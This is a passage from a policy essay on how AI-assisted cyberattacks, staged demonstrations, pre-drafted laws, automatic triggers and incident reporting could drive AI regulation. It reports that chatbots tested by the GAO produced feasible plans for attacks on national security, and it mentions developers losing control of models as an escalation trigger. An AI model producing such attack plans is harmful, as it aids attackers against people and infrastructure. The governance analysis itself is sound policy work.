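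Cyberattacks in October were so bad that people called the month "Black October", a label that Hengesbaugh's *Companies face cyber pain as hackers press AI advantage* takes from the *Wall Street Journal*. In Japan, attackers demanded $50 million from the internet company GMO. Casovan's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* also describes a previously unknown flaw that AI agents found in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. The network company Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts to exploit the flaw within 45 minutes of its announcement. A hospital in New Mexico cancelled all appointments and surgery because of a cyberattack, though patients had little way of knowing whether the hackers had used AI.

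Officials responded quickly with advice, none of which creates legal duties. The NCSC said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). On 5 December the FBI urged organisations to strengthen their defences, just after the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it was responding to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools (Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

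Binding measures have moved more slowly. In September the White House and several AI developers announced a safety commitment that they called "morally binding". In late October members of Congress were still asking companies for information. By early December there was a bill in the House that would have required developers to report quarterly on how far they had automated their own research. That bill and the recommendations California published on 18 November were mainly about AI that improves itself, which is a different hazard from criminals with hacking tools.

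The Korean journalist 신 (2026), in *"해커보다 한발 먼저"…각국, AI 방어·법제화 박차*, contrasts the speed of cyberattacks with the speed of lawmaking. In a case Microsoft published in October, an attacker found a target and gained high-level access in less than three hours, while governments have to review bills, set up new bodies and phase in enforcement.

It is too early to say that the attacks failed to produce binding rules. Birkland allows two years to judge a focusing event, which in this case runs until autumn 2028. If new laws take the median time of the national laws counted earlier, the first should appear around autumn 2027.

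The attacks have some features of a weak focusing event. They were frequent, the harm was spread over many victims, and agencies had warned of them months earlier. The name "Black October" suggests that people still saw them as one event, which could make them a stronger focusing event.

People also disagree about what a rule should cover. The NCSC says attackers are exploiting familiar weaknesses faster, often with cheap open models. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) argue that established security controls can largely contain the threat. If they are right, a duty to update software and retire old systems would help more than a restriction on new AI models, which would not affect open models already in circulation. The PHP flaw is an exception because nobody could install an update for it before the makers knew it existed.

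### Alarms without a disaster

**Staged demonstrations** produce more alarms without causing harm. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, secretly tested four popular AI chatbots. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the chatbots produced feasible plans for attacks that would harm national security and the economy. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had asked for the tests, planned hearings. In December Britain's AI Security Institute said that two models had solved its hardest hacking exercise, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaws. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by advising organisations to expose less to the internet and install updates within hours.

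A demonstration shows a particular danger more clearly than a confusing accident does, but it is easier to ignore. The FDA's exhibition of harmful products in the 1930s did not get its bill through Congress, while the elixir deaths did. Publishing the details of a demonstration can help attackers, but withholding them makes the claim harder to check. Researchers who already believe the danger is extreme may exaggerate an ambiguous result, and a few exaggerated results would make people less likely to believe later demonstrations.

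**Laws drafted in advance** can shorten *L* and raise *q*. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes further and proposes an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development if governments decide to. It would include ways to monitor the specialised chips that developers need. Governments would only have to agree now on being able to impose a halt, and could decide later whether to impose one.

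This separates preparation from the most contentious decision, but the preparation is costly and intrusive. A government could use a system for monitoring chips to favour some companies or to control research for other reasons. Drafts also go out of date. Several recent laws use the computing power that went into training a model to decide which models they cover, but computing power has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. After a shock, legislators may also pass whatever is ready, even if it fits the event badly.

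With **automatic triggers**, the political argument takes place before the event. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the WHO. For AI, *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each state what they would do in a given scenario and what would trigger that action. They could post bonds and lose them if they failed to act. Mengesha argues that AI is developing too quickly for institutions to learn by trial and error, so they have to learn to coordinate before a focusing event.

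A trigger can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one new model in 100 is dangerous, and a test catches 95 per cent of dangerous models but also flags 5 per cent of safe ones. Only about 16 per cent of the flagged models would be dangerous. Delaying every flagged model for 90 days could still be worthwhile if the danger were large enough, but companies would complain about the 84 per cent that were safe. Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while missed dangers let harm build up.

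A trigger can be fast and still leave room for judgment. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) describes the FBI's advice on AI-assisted attacks, which is to contain intrusions automatically but have a person approve payments. Laws could divide decisions similarly, with a short automatic pause that expires unless officials renew it. That would limit the harm from a mistake, though companies could still design models to stay just below the threshold.

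**Incident reporting** gives officials more small events to learn from, if the rules specify which ones to pass on. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and applies them to ten cases. Under these criteria, five cases warranted escalation, two warranted a lower-level alert, and three warranted neither. The hardest cases to classify involved many small harms or near misses.

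They also found that existing laws often don't require a company to report an incident until it has caused harm. Under California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable models, the theft of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then, the thieves may have made many copies. In most cases, the EU's AI Act also requires reporting only after actual harm. Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation if someone stole a model, if a model helped with a weapon of mass destruction, or if a developer lost control of its model.

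Hundreds of moderate cyberattacks can also stay below a threshold that applies to each one separately. EU rules therefore require banks and other financial firms to combine incidents that have the same cause. But if harm is continuous, a trigger based on the total is always active and soon stops being useful. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting instead when harm rises abnormally above a baseline, as banks do with fraud. For AI, this would require years of comparable data, which are mostly held by the companies with the least incentive to share them.

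The study is small, and the researchers tested their own criteria on cases they had chosen. It is also uncertain whether reporting leads to action, since reports of the valve failure at Davis-Besse did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island.
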